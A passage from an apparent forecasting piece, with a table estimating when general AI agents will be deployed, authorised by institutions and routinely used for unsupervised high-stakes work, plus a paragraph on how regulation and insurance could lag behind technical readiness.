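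| Forecast | Rough estimate | Observations that would make it earlier | Observations that would make it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deployment anywhere | By the end of 2027, if not already | Owners document months of varied, unsupervised work with large sums at risk | New assistants still need frequent instructions, or their makers force approvals for payments and deletions |
| First authorised by a major institution | Early 2030s | An insurer covers a general agent without requiring human approval, or an AI company lets agents choose suppliers and pay them | A very large loss leads institutions to withdraw permissions, or they settle on many narrow agents |
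| Routine use | Mid-2030s at the earliest, possibly much later | Several institutions in different industries follow the first within a year or two | The first institutions keep the arrangement experimental or restore human approval |

AI systems that rapidly improved themselves might remove most technical obstacles within months, including agents' poor sense of when they are wrong. But insurers would still need a record of claims, and hospitals would still need licensed staff, unless legislators changed the rules. Without such changes, agents could be ready for unsupervised high-stakes work years before most institutions allowed it.
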